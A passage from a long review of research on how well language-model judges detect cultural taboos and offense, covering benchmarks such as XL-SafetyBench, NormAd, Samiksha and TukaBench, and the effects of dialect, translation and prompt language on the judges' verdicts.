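Ten leading models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, recognized 49.9% of the buried sensitivities on average. Individual models ranged from 11.5% (Llama-4-Maverick) to 76.1% (Gemini-3.1-Pro). Scores varied less between countries than between models, but the differences were still large. A model judge scored these answers, and the last column shows where the researchers compared it with a native annotator.

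| Country | Average of ten models | Best model | Judge checked by a native annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69.5% | 90% | yes |
| South Korea | 59.8% | 89% | yes |
| Indonesia | 52.9% | 82% | no |
| Germany | 51.6% | 72% | yes |
| Japan | 51.5% | 81% | yes |
| Spain | 47.2% | 73% | yes |
| France | 46.1% | 72% | no |
| United Arab Emirates | 44.1% | 81% | yes |
| Türkiye | 38.5% | 64% | no |
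| India | 37.7% | 63% | yes |

The American lead is consistent with models usually knowing the United States best, but the rest of the order does not follow wealth or the amount of text online, since Indonesia is ahead of Germany, Spain and France. Each country has its own 20 sensitivities, so some of the differences may come from harder items. Each country is also tested in only one language, Hindi in India's case, so a low score could reflect the language instead of the norms. Either way, a developer using the best of these models in India could still expect it to miss more than a third of such problems.

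Choi and colleagues also tested the models on the 200 sensitivities with short, direct questions. In the Turkish bread example, the user asks only about throwing bread away, without the surrounding request. The question doesn't mention the taboo, but it contains little else to consider. On average, the models recognized 83.2% of the sensitivities in the direct questions, compared with 49.9% in the scenarios, and every model did worse on the scenarios.

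If the models also miss in the scenarios whatever they miss in the direct questions, missing knowledge accounts for about 17 of the 50 percentage points they lose, and failure to use knowledge they have accounts for the other 33. But the scenarios are also longer, and the user asks for help with something else. A model might recognize the taboo but leave it out because the user only wanted a shopping list.

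Gifts and symbols, a category that includes unlucky numbers, unlucky colors and the French chrysanthemums, was the hardest of the six, with 31.5% recognized.

The best of the 27 country-specific models, South Korea's EXAONE-236B, recognized only 30% of the problems in the Korean scenarios, compared with 89% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Country-specific models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) averaged 1.1%, and those with more than 50 billion averaged 13.8%. Developers therefore can't assume that a locally built model, even a large one, will judge local offense well.

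A judge's task lies somewhere between the direct question and the scenario. The judge reads the whole exchange, including the shopping list, but it is told to look for offense, so it is less likely to be distracted and should miss fewer problems than the tested models did. The same instruction may also lead it to flag harmless details, as happened with the gestures. These studies do not measure how well a current model judges a long exchange when it is told to look for offense but given no hint about the norm.

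### Recognizing a stated taboo and discovering one

A judge with a note that writing a person's name in red is taboo in South Korea only has to check whether the answer to the request from Seoul includes names in red. A judge without the note has to check whether Koreans might mind any detail of the answer, including the date, food, gifts, seating and ink. To do this, it has to recall a norm that the text doesn't mention and decide whether it applies to a party. It will miss the offense if it makes a mistake at any of these steps.

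The search also creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose a request contains 20 harmless details and a judge wrongly objects to each one 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, the judge will raise a false alarm on about 33% of such requests (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>). A judge that checks a single stated norm has only one chance to make this error.

An older experiment shows the benefit of stating the norm. For *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, using norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on interviews with members of each community. In one story, a guest in Egypt empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal, although it is polite there to leave a little. The model has to classify the behavior as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral (neither following nor breaking the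 norm). The researchers varied how much they told the model.

| Information given with the story | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 51–56% | not tested |
| Country and a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| The specific rule | 87.6% | 95.6% |

Stating the rule raised the best score by more than 30 points compared with giving only the country's name. Stating the general value helped much less, which suggests that a rubric about "respect for local customs" would not help much either. The human results show that outsiders can also judge the stories well when they are given the rule. The 95.6% comes from two graduate students from India who judged 480 stories from all the world's cultural regions. The 91.6% comes from people judging stories about their own country (India, China or South Korea). It is only a rough estimate of how well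 locals judge, because it is based on 36 stories.

The 87.6% was GPT-4's score, and GPT-4 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to write the stories. The next best model scored 81.8%. Annotators who checked 300 stories confirmed the parts of the items, including the labels, 84.2% of the time on average, so some of the models' errors are probably errors in the data. These models are all several generations old, and current ones would presumably score higher at every level. The gap between the levels is more likely to persist, since Choi and colleagues found a similar drop in much newer models when the taboo was harder to spot.

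Even when given the rule, the models had two weaknesses that matter for a judge. On neutral stories, where the rule had no bearing on what the character did, the best models averaged only 42%, compared with 98% for the students. The models apparently treated the rule as relevant because they were given it. A developer who gives a judge an answer key therefore needs to include cases the key doesn't apply to. The models also did worst on gifts, where norms can specify the number, color and wrapping of a present.

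In *NormAd*, Rao and colleagues found that models recognized acceptable behavior more reliably than violations, whereas the gesture models flagged offense nearly everywhere. The studies used different models and material, but the wording of their questions probably also contributed to the difference. Rao and colleagues asked whether a character's behavior was acceptable, which favors a yes. In the gesture study, Yerukola and colleagues asked for a level of offensiveness and told the models to consider religious, historical, generational and minority perspectives. A developer can probably shift a model's errors from misses to false alarms by making similar changes to the prompt, without improving the model's knowledge.

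### The check on XL-SafetyBench's judge

The scores in the country table depend on GPT-5.2, which judged whether each answer recognized the problem. It agreed with human annotators on 87.6% of 350 answers (kappa 0.75). These were 50 answers from each of seven countries, with one native annotator per country. GPT-5.2's judgments were not compared with a person's for the other three countries, including Türkiye, which has the second-lowest score.

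Choi and colleagues do not report agreement for individual countries. With 50 answers, a single country's rate would be uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction. Kappa was 0.75 for all seven countries and 0.72 without India and the United Arab Emirates, so the judge probably did not do much worse in those two countries than in the other five. However, kappa also depends on how many answers of each kind the sample contains.

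The researchers tried two other judges on the same five countries. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.77 with the human annotators and Qwen3.5-397B reached 0.71, so the choice of judge made little difference. The researchers also simulated random errors in the judge's labels 1,000 times to see how far the results would change. This kind of simulation can't rule out a systematic bias, such as consistently overlooking one country's norms.

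The check is also weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 would detect offense by itself, because its task was to detect warnings. An answer that recognizes the bread problem will normally explain the taboo, so the judge can get the norm from the answer itself. The judge also needs no information about Türkiye to mark an answer with no warning as unaware. Local knowledge matters mainly when an answer warns about the wrong thing, such as the cost of the bread or a custom that doesn't exist. A judge without that knowledge might accept such a warning, and the pooled figures don't show how often that happened.

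### Taboos that are missing from the tests

All four tests depend on norms that someone has already written down. He et al. collected theirs from websites and acknowledge that cultures with little online documentation or small language communities are missing. Yerukola et al. began with published guides, and the Cultural Atlas records mainly the dominant customs of each country. In XL-SafetyBench, native speakers could reject or rank the sensitivities that the model proposed, but they were not asked to add their own.

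Models are trained on much of the same web text that researchers search for taboos. They have therefore probably seen the taboos that are easy to find, so scores on these tests probably overstate what a judge knows about a poorly represented culture. Even these scores are lower for less well represented cultures. In tests by He and colleagues, accuracy was lower for Orthodox Europe and for West and South Asia than for English-speaking countries and Western Europe. In *NormAd*, the better models did worse on African and Islamic countries than on English-speaking ones, and in the gesture study GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B were most accurate on Northern and Western Europe.

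National tests can also miss minority taboos. He et al. label taboos that belong to one ethnic or religious group separately from national ones. The Tu, an ethnic group in China, for example, have a taboo on eating horse, mule or donkey meat. A judge told only that the user is in China cannot apply this taboo properly, because a warning about a donkey-meat recipe would be right for a Tu reader but a false alarm for most other people there.

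## How the language of a text changes the verdict

A judge could know every taboo in South Korea and still miss one because it misread the Korean sentence containing it. Most tests of taboo knowledge use plain sentences in a standard language. Real comments and chatbot answers also contain dialect, slang, jokes and sometimes two languages at once. A judge has to understand them before it can apply any norm.

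### Where reading goes wrong

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers build the list from the most common letter sequences in a large sample of text. A common English word is therefore usually one token, while a word from a language that was rare in the sample is split into several. In Yorùbá, accent marks distinguish words such as ọkọ (husband) and ọkọ̀ (vehicle), and the split can separate a mark from its letter. But the languages whose words are split most also tend to have the least training text, so it is hard to attribute a model's poor score as a judge in Yorùbá to tokenization alone.

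Some insults exist only in writing. *Cracking the Code* (2025), a study of implicit hate speech, includes a Chinese comment that seems to call homosexuality true love. The writer has replaced the character for "love" (爱) with one that sounds the same (艾) and begins the Chinese word for AIDS. The English version loses the pun, so the sentence reads as friendly. A judge reading the Chinese has to notice the wrong character and recognize it as a deliberate pun instead of a typing error.

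Dialect affects some models far more than others. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three small models to rate the toxicity of the same statements in 60 language varieties. They produced most of these versions by machine translation or automatic conversion. Mistral-NeMo-8B's accuracy differed by an average of 12.5 percentage points between standard Finnish and Finnish dialects, while the difference for the other two models was about one point. A model can also fail to give a usable verdict. All three models followed the required output format on over 92% of English items, but in Bengali Mistral-NeMo-8B did so 46.5 percentage points less often than the best model.

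Many people mix languages within a sentence. For *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had a model rewrite 419 pairs of English answers in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English. One answer in each pair follows the user's instruction better, and four judges picked the better answer in each version. Their verdicts differed from their English ones in 10.7% to 12.9% of the mixed-language comparisons and 11.1% to 14.4% of the Chinese ones. If the language made no difference, the changes would correct about as many verdicts as they spoiled, but GPT-4.1 Mini's figures imply that mixing the languages spoiled about 9% of its verdicts and corrected only about 3%. The rewriting may have altered some answers, though removing 19 suspicious items changed the results little.

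Honorifics are another difficulty. Korean and Japanese speakers show respect through verb endings and special vocabulary. A chatbot that addresses an elderly customer with the endings people use among close friends can offend her even if the content is courteous. An English translation of the answer will usually be the same whichever endings the chatbot uses.

Idioms and nicknames can be hard to understand even when the grammar is simple. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a system that helps people moderate comments from other cultures, describes a Korean comment on a news report about a suicide bombing at a Pakistani mosque. The comment warns readers that they'll end up the same way if "Dori Dori" wins an election. The nickname mocks former president Yoon Suk-yeol for his habit of turning his head from side to side during speeches. A literal translation doesn't convey the mockery, so the system has a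 language model explain such terms to the moderator.

Sometimes a text doesn't contain enough information for anyone to judge it, because the words alone don't show who wrote them or in what tone. In a study of reclaimed slurs, Chance and colleagues asked annotators to suppose that a post's author belonged to the targeted group and say whether the slur expressed pride or was insider talk. They then asked whether the use was derogatory if the annotators assumed nothing about the author. The instructions said that derogatory uses can include mock impoliteness, as when friends insult each other for fun.

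### The same content in different languages

Researchers can separate the effects of language and content by giving a judge the same items in several languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with five models and 25 languages, using reading questions, mathematics, translations, summaries and dialogues. They treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa. They report an average of about 0.3, but their listed results average only 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

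These figures are hard to interpret because every answer in the study was a correct reference answer. A good judge should approve nearly all of them, and kappa is unstable when nearly all verdicts are the same. The last column of the table shows how often a judge gave the same verdict in two randomly chosen languages, as estimated from the published accuracy and kappa.

| Judge and material | Correct answers approved | Kappa across languages | Same verdict in two languages |
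|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama had similarly low kappas, but GPT-3.5 was very stable, while Llama did barely better than the 54% expected by chance. GPT-4o had by far the highest kappa of the three but was less stable than GPT-3.5. The average of 0.3 therefore doesn't show that judges are erratic on every task. Because the study contained no bad answers, it could detect only false alarms and can't show whether a judge catches an error in English that it misses in Telugu.

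In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, translated exam questions in 15 languages and had them choose between a right and a wrong answer. Accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yorùbá, where some judges scored close to chance. The gap between languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. This suggests that reading difficulties matter more for social questions, which are closer to cultural offense. But a judge that reads the options correctly may still fail these questions because it doesn't know the answer in that language.

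Two African languages are also a small sample of the languages that models handle badly. None of the 33 studies that Doğruöz and colleagues reviewed covers an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

The closest evidence on cultural judgments comes from *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. The researchers used Google Translate to put chatbot answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and asked six judges yes-or-no questions about each answer. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for two of the questions, on 56 requests related to violence and other overt harms.

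| Question to the judge | One judge across six languages | Six judges in one language |
|---|---|---|
| Did the answer refuse the request? | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Did it consider the cultural cues in the request? | 0.02 to 0.80 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

A refusal is easy to recognize in any language, but on the cultural question the six judges agreed no more than they would by chance. This was true even in English, so language can't be the only problem. The researchers read one judge's explanations in English and Hindi and found that it sometimes checked whether an answer mentioned anything cultural and sometimes whether the answer stereotyped people. A narrower question, such as whether the answer breaks a stated norm, would probably produce more consistent verdicts.

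*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) tested whether a judge ranks models in the same order in related languages. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications, and GPT-5-mini scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar across the three languages. For coherence, the paper reports rank correlations of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, which would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

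However, the average coherence scores in the same paper rank the six models in almost the same order in all three languages, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.8 or higher, so the reported breakdown is doubtful. A second task, in which the judge had to infer a dialogue's original specifications, such as the industry, gives better evidence of instability. GPT-4.1-mini's dialogues came first in Estonian, with a score of 0.62, but scored only 0.34 in Finnish, behind three other models. Since the models wrote new dialogues in each language, some of this difference may come from the dialogues rather than the judge.

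### Why consistency is not correctness

A judge can be consistent across languages and still miss offenses. It might miss the same six of every ten in each language, or never flag any. In the study with translated chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini came close to the second case. On 300 answers to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, it gave the same verdict on the cultural question every time, in all six languages. Its raw agreement with itself was 100%, but a judge that always gives the same verdict can't distinguish a sensitive answer from an insensitive one.

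In their dialect study, Faisal and colleagues report an average dialectal consistency of 96%, but the models matched the human labels only 49% of the time. The consistency score compares accuracy rates instead of individual verdicts. A judge that rated only the first half of the statements correctly in one dialect and only the second half in another would score 100%, despite being right about different statements. The human labels also came from the English originals, so they don't show how speakers of the dialects would react.

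A judge of cultural offense should sometimes give a text and its translation different verdicts. The Chinese pun about AIDS is an insult and its English translation is not, so a judge that gives both the same verdict must be wrong about one of them. Consistency tests work best for content whose meaning and effect survive translation, such as a mathematical solution or a direct threat. For other content, a change of verdict is a reason to review the item, and only people who know the language can determine which verdict is right.

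### The language of the instructions

Developers can write a judge's instructions in English or in the language of the text. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compares these options using four judges and texts in 27 languages. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers that deserved high scores. With instructions in the language of the text, Gemma 3 gave scores averaging 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale than with English instructions, while Aya Expanse gave scores averaging 0.32 points lower. Aya's average score for Yorùbá texts fell by 2.16 points, although its developers had trained it for multilingual use. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor translations may explain part of the drop.

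The researchers also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of 12,565 machine translations involving African languages. The table gives the rank correlations, including those obtained when the judge first translates the text into English.

| Judge | English instructions | Instructions in the language of the text | Text translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
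| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Instructions in the language of the text helped three judges slightly but made Aya much worse. Translating the text first gave worse results than English instructions for all four judges, probably because the ratings concerned translation quality and translating a clumsy sentence back into English can hide its faults. Chung and Freienthal found that having a native speaker translate their judge's instructions into Estonian had almost no effect, changing scores by less than 0.05. Since no single choice suits every judge, developers need to test the instructions with the model they intend to use.

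The language of a prompt can also change which culture a model assumes. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice that contained no cultural information and put them to five models in six languages. They translated the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture, such as Indian, Chinese or Western. That model assigned most answers to the culture associated with the language of the question. It had to choose one of six cultures, and people didn't check its choices, so the result may be exaggerated.

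In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on a judge, Jain and Chopra asked one model, Qwen3-14B, over 750 factual questions about the cultures of 29 regions. Its accuracy varied significantly with the language of the questions. Adding random strings of characters to the questions did not produce comparable variation.

These experiments tested models that answer questions, but a judge may make similar assumptions. People speak French in Dakar and Montreal as well as in Paris, and a judge given a French text but no country might apply the norms of France to all three. If the prompt names the user's country, the judge doesn't have to infer it from the language, but in earlier experiments with GPT-4, naming a country didn't always improve predictions of local opinion.

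### Judging through an English translation

Because many judges work best in English, developers may prefer to translate a text before judging it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, tested this in 17 languages, using texts that people had labeled for toxicity. It measured the probability that a system scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. The researchers mostly used classifiers, which are small models trained only to detect toxicity.

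Translating a text into English and using an English classifier worked better than the best general-purpose classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. This comparison favored translation, because the researchers used the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, and translation had more combinations to choose from. But when the same multilingual classifier judged both the original and the translated text, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. Compared with classifiers trained on similar texts in the original language, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

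Translation can expose a lot of toxicity that a model weak in the original language would miss. Its advantage was greatest for languages with plenty of web text and good translation systems, and smallest for the languages where developers most need help. On translated texts from low-resource languages, the classifiers outperformed language models acting as judges in six of seven cases. Newer judges may have narrowed this gap.

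Language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, which can remove the items a judge most needs to see. More training on translation reduced these refusals, but it could make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

Translation can also soften an insult. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) examined the errors of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a test set of 2,039 tweets. In the Spanish data, 61 errors involved regional slang or idioms, which Google Translate had often made milder. Spanish is one of the languages translation systems handle best, so the softening could well be greater in a language with little training data.

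Translation can also add offense. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) found that systems sometimes translated the English word "queer" into Spanish as "marica", which is much more offensive. A judge reading such a translation would wrongly attribute the translator's insult to the tested model. Added toxicity has become rare, at least in ordinary text. Using an automatic classifier, *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found it in fewer than 1.5% of translations in tests covering 207 languages. That figure doesn't measure how often translators soften insults, because the source sentences were harmless.

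A developer can reduce these risks by having the judge assess both the original and the translation, then asking a native speaker to review any items where the verdicts differ. This would catch the Chinese pun if the judge recognized it in the original. If the judge missed it, both verdicts would be "inoffensive" and nobody would review the comment.

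## Agreement between model judges and native speakers

If a judge misses an offense in both a text and its translation, native speakers can expose the error by labeling the same answers. Several research teams have compared judges with native speakers in languages that have little training data, though none set out to measure cultural offense. They compared judgments of whether an answer suited local circumstances, complied with a harmful request, or used correct language. How relevant each comparison is to offense depends on the understanding or knowledge needed to agree with people.

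### The first comparisons

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's scores for generated text with about 20,000 ratings by native speakers of eight languages. GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than the native speakers did. The ratings mostly concerned the quality of the text, but an equally lenient judge of offense would miss much of what native speakers find offensive.

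*Pariksha* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison in ten Indian languages. The model judge and human raters agreed fairly well on which of two answers was better. They agreed less when scoring answers one at a time, and also when answers depended on local culture. The finding about local culture is more relevant to offense, although the raters were judging the quality of the answers, not whether they insulted anyone. The model judges in both studies are now several generations old.

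### Samiksha's ratings

Some of the same researchers later built *Samiksha*, a test with 23,785 questions in 11 languages used in India, including Indian English. Native speakers wrote the questions about health, law, education and money, and the researchers told them to ask things they really wanted to know. One Kannada speaker with diabetes asked how to control it without tablets. Seventeen models answered the questions, and people rated the answers from 14 of them.

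In the first of two tasks, the raters scored one answer at a time on four criteria. For content and for language, they ticked problems on a checklist, such as "too long", "missing important details" or "bad choice of words". On each of these two criteria, an answer scored 3 if it had no problems, 2 if it had one, and 1 if it had two or more. The raters also rated, on three levels, how far they would trust the answer and how much understanding of their local context it showed. The overall score is the average of the four. In the second task, raters saw two answers and chose the better one, or declared both good or both bad.

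Bhat and colleagues then gave both tasks to four model judges: Qwen3-235B-Instruct, Kimi-K2-Instruct, Gemma-3-27B and Sarvam-M, which was built in India. All four have publicly available weights, so the researchers could afford to run more than a million evaluations on their own machines.

The overall rank correlation between judges and people was 0.27 (Kendall's tau), which means they put about 58 of the 91 pairs of models in the same order and 33 in the opposite order. With only 14 models, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in five.

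Much of the disagreement concerned a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Task | People's top model | GPT-5's rank with people | GPT-5's rank with the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer at a time | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | last of 14 | first |
| Choosing the better of two answers | Gemma-3-27B | second | first |

In the single scores, the judges ranked GPT-5 first of the 14 models and people ranked it last. If the published correlation refers to these scores, the judges and people ranked 33 pairs of models in opposite orders, and 13 of those pairs include GPT-5. Without GPT-5, the correlation would be about 0.49, which is still only moderate but suggests that the judges were less erratic than the published correlation would indicate.

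People's scores for the best and worst models differed by only 0.25 points on the scale from 1 to 3, but GPT-5 scored well below the average of 2.57 and ranked in the bottom five on every criterion. In a sample of answers the researchers read, GPT-5's were often wordy and full of jargon and abbreviations, with too little advice that an Indian user could act on. Its non-English answers also had faults in the language itself.

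The model judges had the same checklist and found almost none of these problems. They gave GPT-5 an average of 2.97 out of 3 for content. Since each ticked problem lowers the score by at least one point, they found a content problem in at most about 3% of its answers. GPT-5 was not one of the judges, so a preference for its own writing can't explain the result.

### Scoring one answer and comparing two

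The task also affected how people ranked GPT-5, which came last when they scored answers one at a time and second when they compared them. Its low score therefore can't be explained only by poor quality that the model judges missed.

The scoring rule may explain part of the difference, because the checklist counts flaws regardless of how serious they are, while a reader comparing two answers decides which flaws matter. Suppose one answer about home loans is thorough but too long and contains an irrelevant paragraph, and another is short and leaves out the interest rates. The first has two content problems and scores 1, while the second has one and scores 2. A reader may still prefer the first because it contains the information she needs.

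Counting how often a model offends requires labeling each answer, since an insulting answer can still win a comparison. But the judges and the people were also judging answers one at a time when their disagreement about GPT-5 was greatest, and *Pariksha* had also found weaker agreement on that task.

In the comparisons, the judges also had fewer options than the human raters. The raters could declare both answers bad, and did so in 23.8% of comparisons overall and 39.3% of those in Tamil. The judges could choose only the first answer, the second answer or "not sure", and their instructions reserved "not sure" for answers that were equally good or completely unintelligible. A judge that followed these instructions would usually name a winner even when people found neither answer acceptable. The instructions listed helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, completeness and safety as criteria, but not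 local fit.

### Judging local relevance without a location

The question about local context is the part of *Samiksha* closest to cultural offense. Human raters answered it from their own experience and recorded a spoken explanation. Their scores differed more between models on this criterion than on any other, with a gap of 0.30 points between the best and worst models.

The model judges answered the same question but weren't told where the user lived. Their prompt named the language and the topic, and told them to infer the cultural context from the language and the question. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that judges can't be expected to assess cultural relevance meaningfully this way. They kept cultural relevance as a criterion so that the judges' task would match the people's.

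Bengali is the main language of both Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal, so the language alone doesn't identify a user's country. When a Bengali speaker in India asked whether it was safe to pay an electricity bill online, a chatbot referred to bKash, Nagad and Rocket, which are payment services in Bangladesh. An Indian rater can see that the answer is about the wrong country, but a model judge given only the language can't determine whether the answer is right. The missing information would also affect judgments of offense, because a beef dish is an ordinary suggestion for a dinner in Dhaka but could offend many Hindu guests in Kolkata.

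Telling the judge which country the user is in would not solve every such problem. The researchers discussed some of the answers with civil society organizations, and one from Nagaland, a state in the far northeast of India, objected to the career advice. The chatbots tended to recommend vocational courses in digital technology or AI. The organization said young people there more often hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work. A judge told only that the user was in India would probably have accepted the chatbots' advice.

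Without a location, the judges scored local relevance generously, giving it the highest average of the four criteria, 2.72. The best-scoring models reached 2.99, so the judges found complete local understanding in nearly all of those models' answers. Their relevance scores also correlated closely with their content scores, so they may have been recording a general impression of each answer instead of assessing its local fit separately. The judges and the human raters did agree in giving Kimi-K2-Instruct a top score for relevance.

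An answer can lack local relevance without offending anyone, as when advice to an Indian farmer ignores Indian insurance schemes. But judging either relevance or offense requires local knowledge that the text doesn't supply. A model judge that considers nearly every answer locally suitable when people do not is unlikely to notice many breaches of local norms, although *Samiksha* did not test this directly.

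### Agreement among the judges

The four judges agreed with one another in 92% of the comparisons between two answers, but all four made the same error of rating GPT-5 highly, perhaps because models trained on similar data come to favor similar writing. A developer who checked one judge against another would probably have concluded that the verdicts were reliable, and a majority vote would have repeated the error. Checking agreement between judges is useful mainly when agreement is low, because then at least one judge must be wrong.

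In single scoring, the judges gave the same score only 45% of the time, but most differences were small. On English answers, any two judges' averages were within half a point in more than 98% of cases. The lowest rate was 86.1%, between Qwen3-235B-Instruct and Sarvam-M on answers in Assamese, which has the fewest resources of the 11 languages.

Two people rated many of the same answers, so in principle a model judge could be measured against how often the two raters agree, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. Bhat and colleagues report that the top three models were the same with either rater's scores, but the middle of the ranking was less stable. They compared the raters' rankings of models, not their verdicts on individual answers, so we can't tell from the study whether a judge agrees with a native speaker less often than a second native speaker would.

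### Adding human-labeled examples to the prompt

Bhat and colleagues also tested whether examples of human ratings would make the judges' ratings agree more closely with people's. They added several rated answers to the prompts of Sarvam-M and Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Each example came from the same language and subject area as the answer being judged, and both human raters had fully agreed on it.

Sarvam-M's rank correlation with people rose by 80%, from a level that could easily be chance (p above 0.19) to one that is unlikely to be (p = 0.014). These figures correspond to a rise from about 0.27 to 0.49 across 14 models. The judge ordered about 68 of the 91 pairs of models as people did, up from 58. Half of the ten additional pairs came from GPT-5 falling from first place to sixth, though people had ranked it last.

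Qwen3-235B-Instruct improved much less. Its judgments had been closer to people's from the start, and its top three models had matched theirs in nine of the 11 languages.

The examples probably helped by showing Sarvam-M how strict the raters were, for instance about long answers. A few examples could similarly show a judge of offense where local annotators draw the line between rude and acceptable, but only for norms the model has already learned or that the examples happen to include. The trial also measured only how well the judge ranked whole models, which can improve while it still misjudges many individual answers.

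### Safety labels in six African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked newer and stronger judges against native speakers. The researchers collected 1,500 chatbot answers to harmful requests, 250 in each of six African languages. Three native speakers per language labeled each answer as complying with the request, refusing it, or missing the point, which usually meant that the chatbot had not understood. The researchers used the majority label as the human reference and left out answers that received three different labels.

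The table shows how often each judge gave the same label as the majority. The second column gives the annotators' most common label in each language and its share of the answers.

| Language | Annotators' most common label | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | refused, 62% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | complied, 48% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | complied, 42% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
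| Yorùbá | missed the point, 39% | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | missed the point, 51% | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | missed the point, 63% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| Average | | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% |

Even the best judge disagreed with the annotators on about three answers in ten. The two newer judges were only three to four points better than GPT-4.1 on average, and they were worse in Swahili.

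Kappa allows a rough comparison with other studies. Across all six languages, the annotators used the three labels almost equally often, so any judge would agree with them about a third of the time by chance. The averages in the table therefore correspond to kappas of roughly 0.48 to 0.54. GPT-5.2 reached 0.75 in XL-SafetyBench, where it had a hint about the cultural problem. A judge doesn't need to know local taboos to see whether a chatbot complied with a request, so ignorance of them can't explain the lower figures here.

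Agreement was lowest in Amharic for all three judges. Averaged over the judges, it was highest in Swahili, though Gemini 3.5 and Opus 5 both did slightly better in Hausa. Agreement also depends on the mix of labels in each language. Labeling every Amharic answer "missed the point" would have matched the annotators about as often as the judges did. In Swahili, labeling every answer "refused" would have produced about 62% agreement, and the judges exceeded this by 10 to 18 points. In Hausa, every judge exceeded the equivalent rule by at least 22 points, so by this standard the judges were more informative in Hausa than in Swahili.

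Akinode and colleagues suspect that the Amharic result is explained by the language's Ge'ez script, which models split into many more tokens than Latin text. But the Amharic answers were also harder for people to label. The published percentages imply that the annotators gave three different labels to roughly one in eight Amharic answers, compared with about one in 25 in Swahili and one in 30 in Hausa. Some of the judges' apparent errors in Amharic may therefore reflect uncertain human labels.

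All three judges also agreed with the annotators more on the tested models that refused more often. According to the annotators, GPT-5.2 and Grok-4 refused just over half of the requests, while the other three models refused about a fifth to a quarter. GPT-4.1's agreement with the annotators was 71 to 72% for the first two models and 60 to 62% for the other three. The other two judges showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Refusals are formulaic and easy to recognize. It is harder to decide whether a long answer in Igbo does what the user asked or wanders off the subject.

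Refusals seldom contain anything offensive, so a judge of cultural offense mostly has to read the harder kind of answer. The check in *TukaBench* is good evidence that even recent judges have trouble understanding answers in these languages, and this trouble would carry over to judging offense. Judging offense also requires knowing the relevant norms, and the check provides no evidence of what the judges know about Hausa or Amhara norms. Agreement rates alone also don't show whether the judges' errors were mostly misses or false alarms.

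AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, have also compared a model judge's safety labels with those of human annotators. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports on their joint exercise, led by Singapore's institute, which tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The institutes found that the judge's reliability varied. Their categories covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but not cultural offense.

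### Language quality in Bashkir

A model judge may also fail to detect that a text is barely in the right language. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) had six models generate short texts in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in the Russian republic of Bashkortostan. Three native speakers scored 100 of the texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of language, and three small model judges (seven or eight billion parameters) scored the models' texts on the same criteria.

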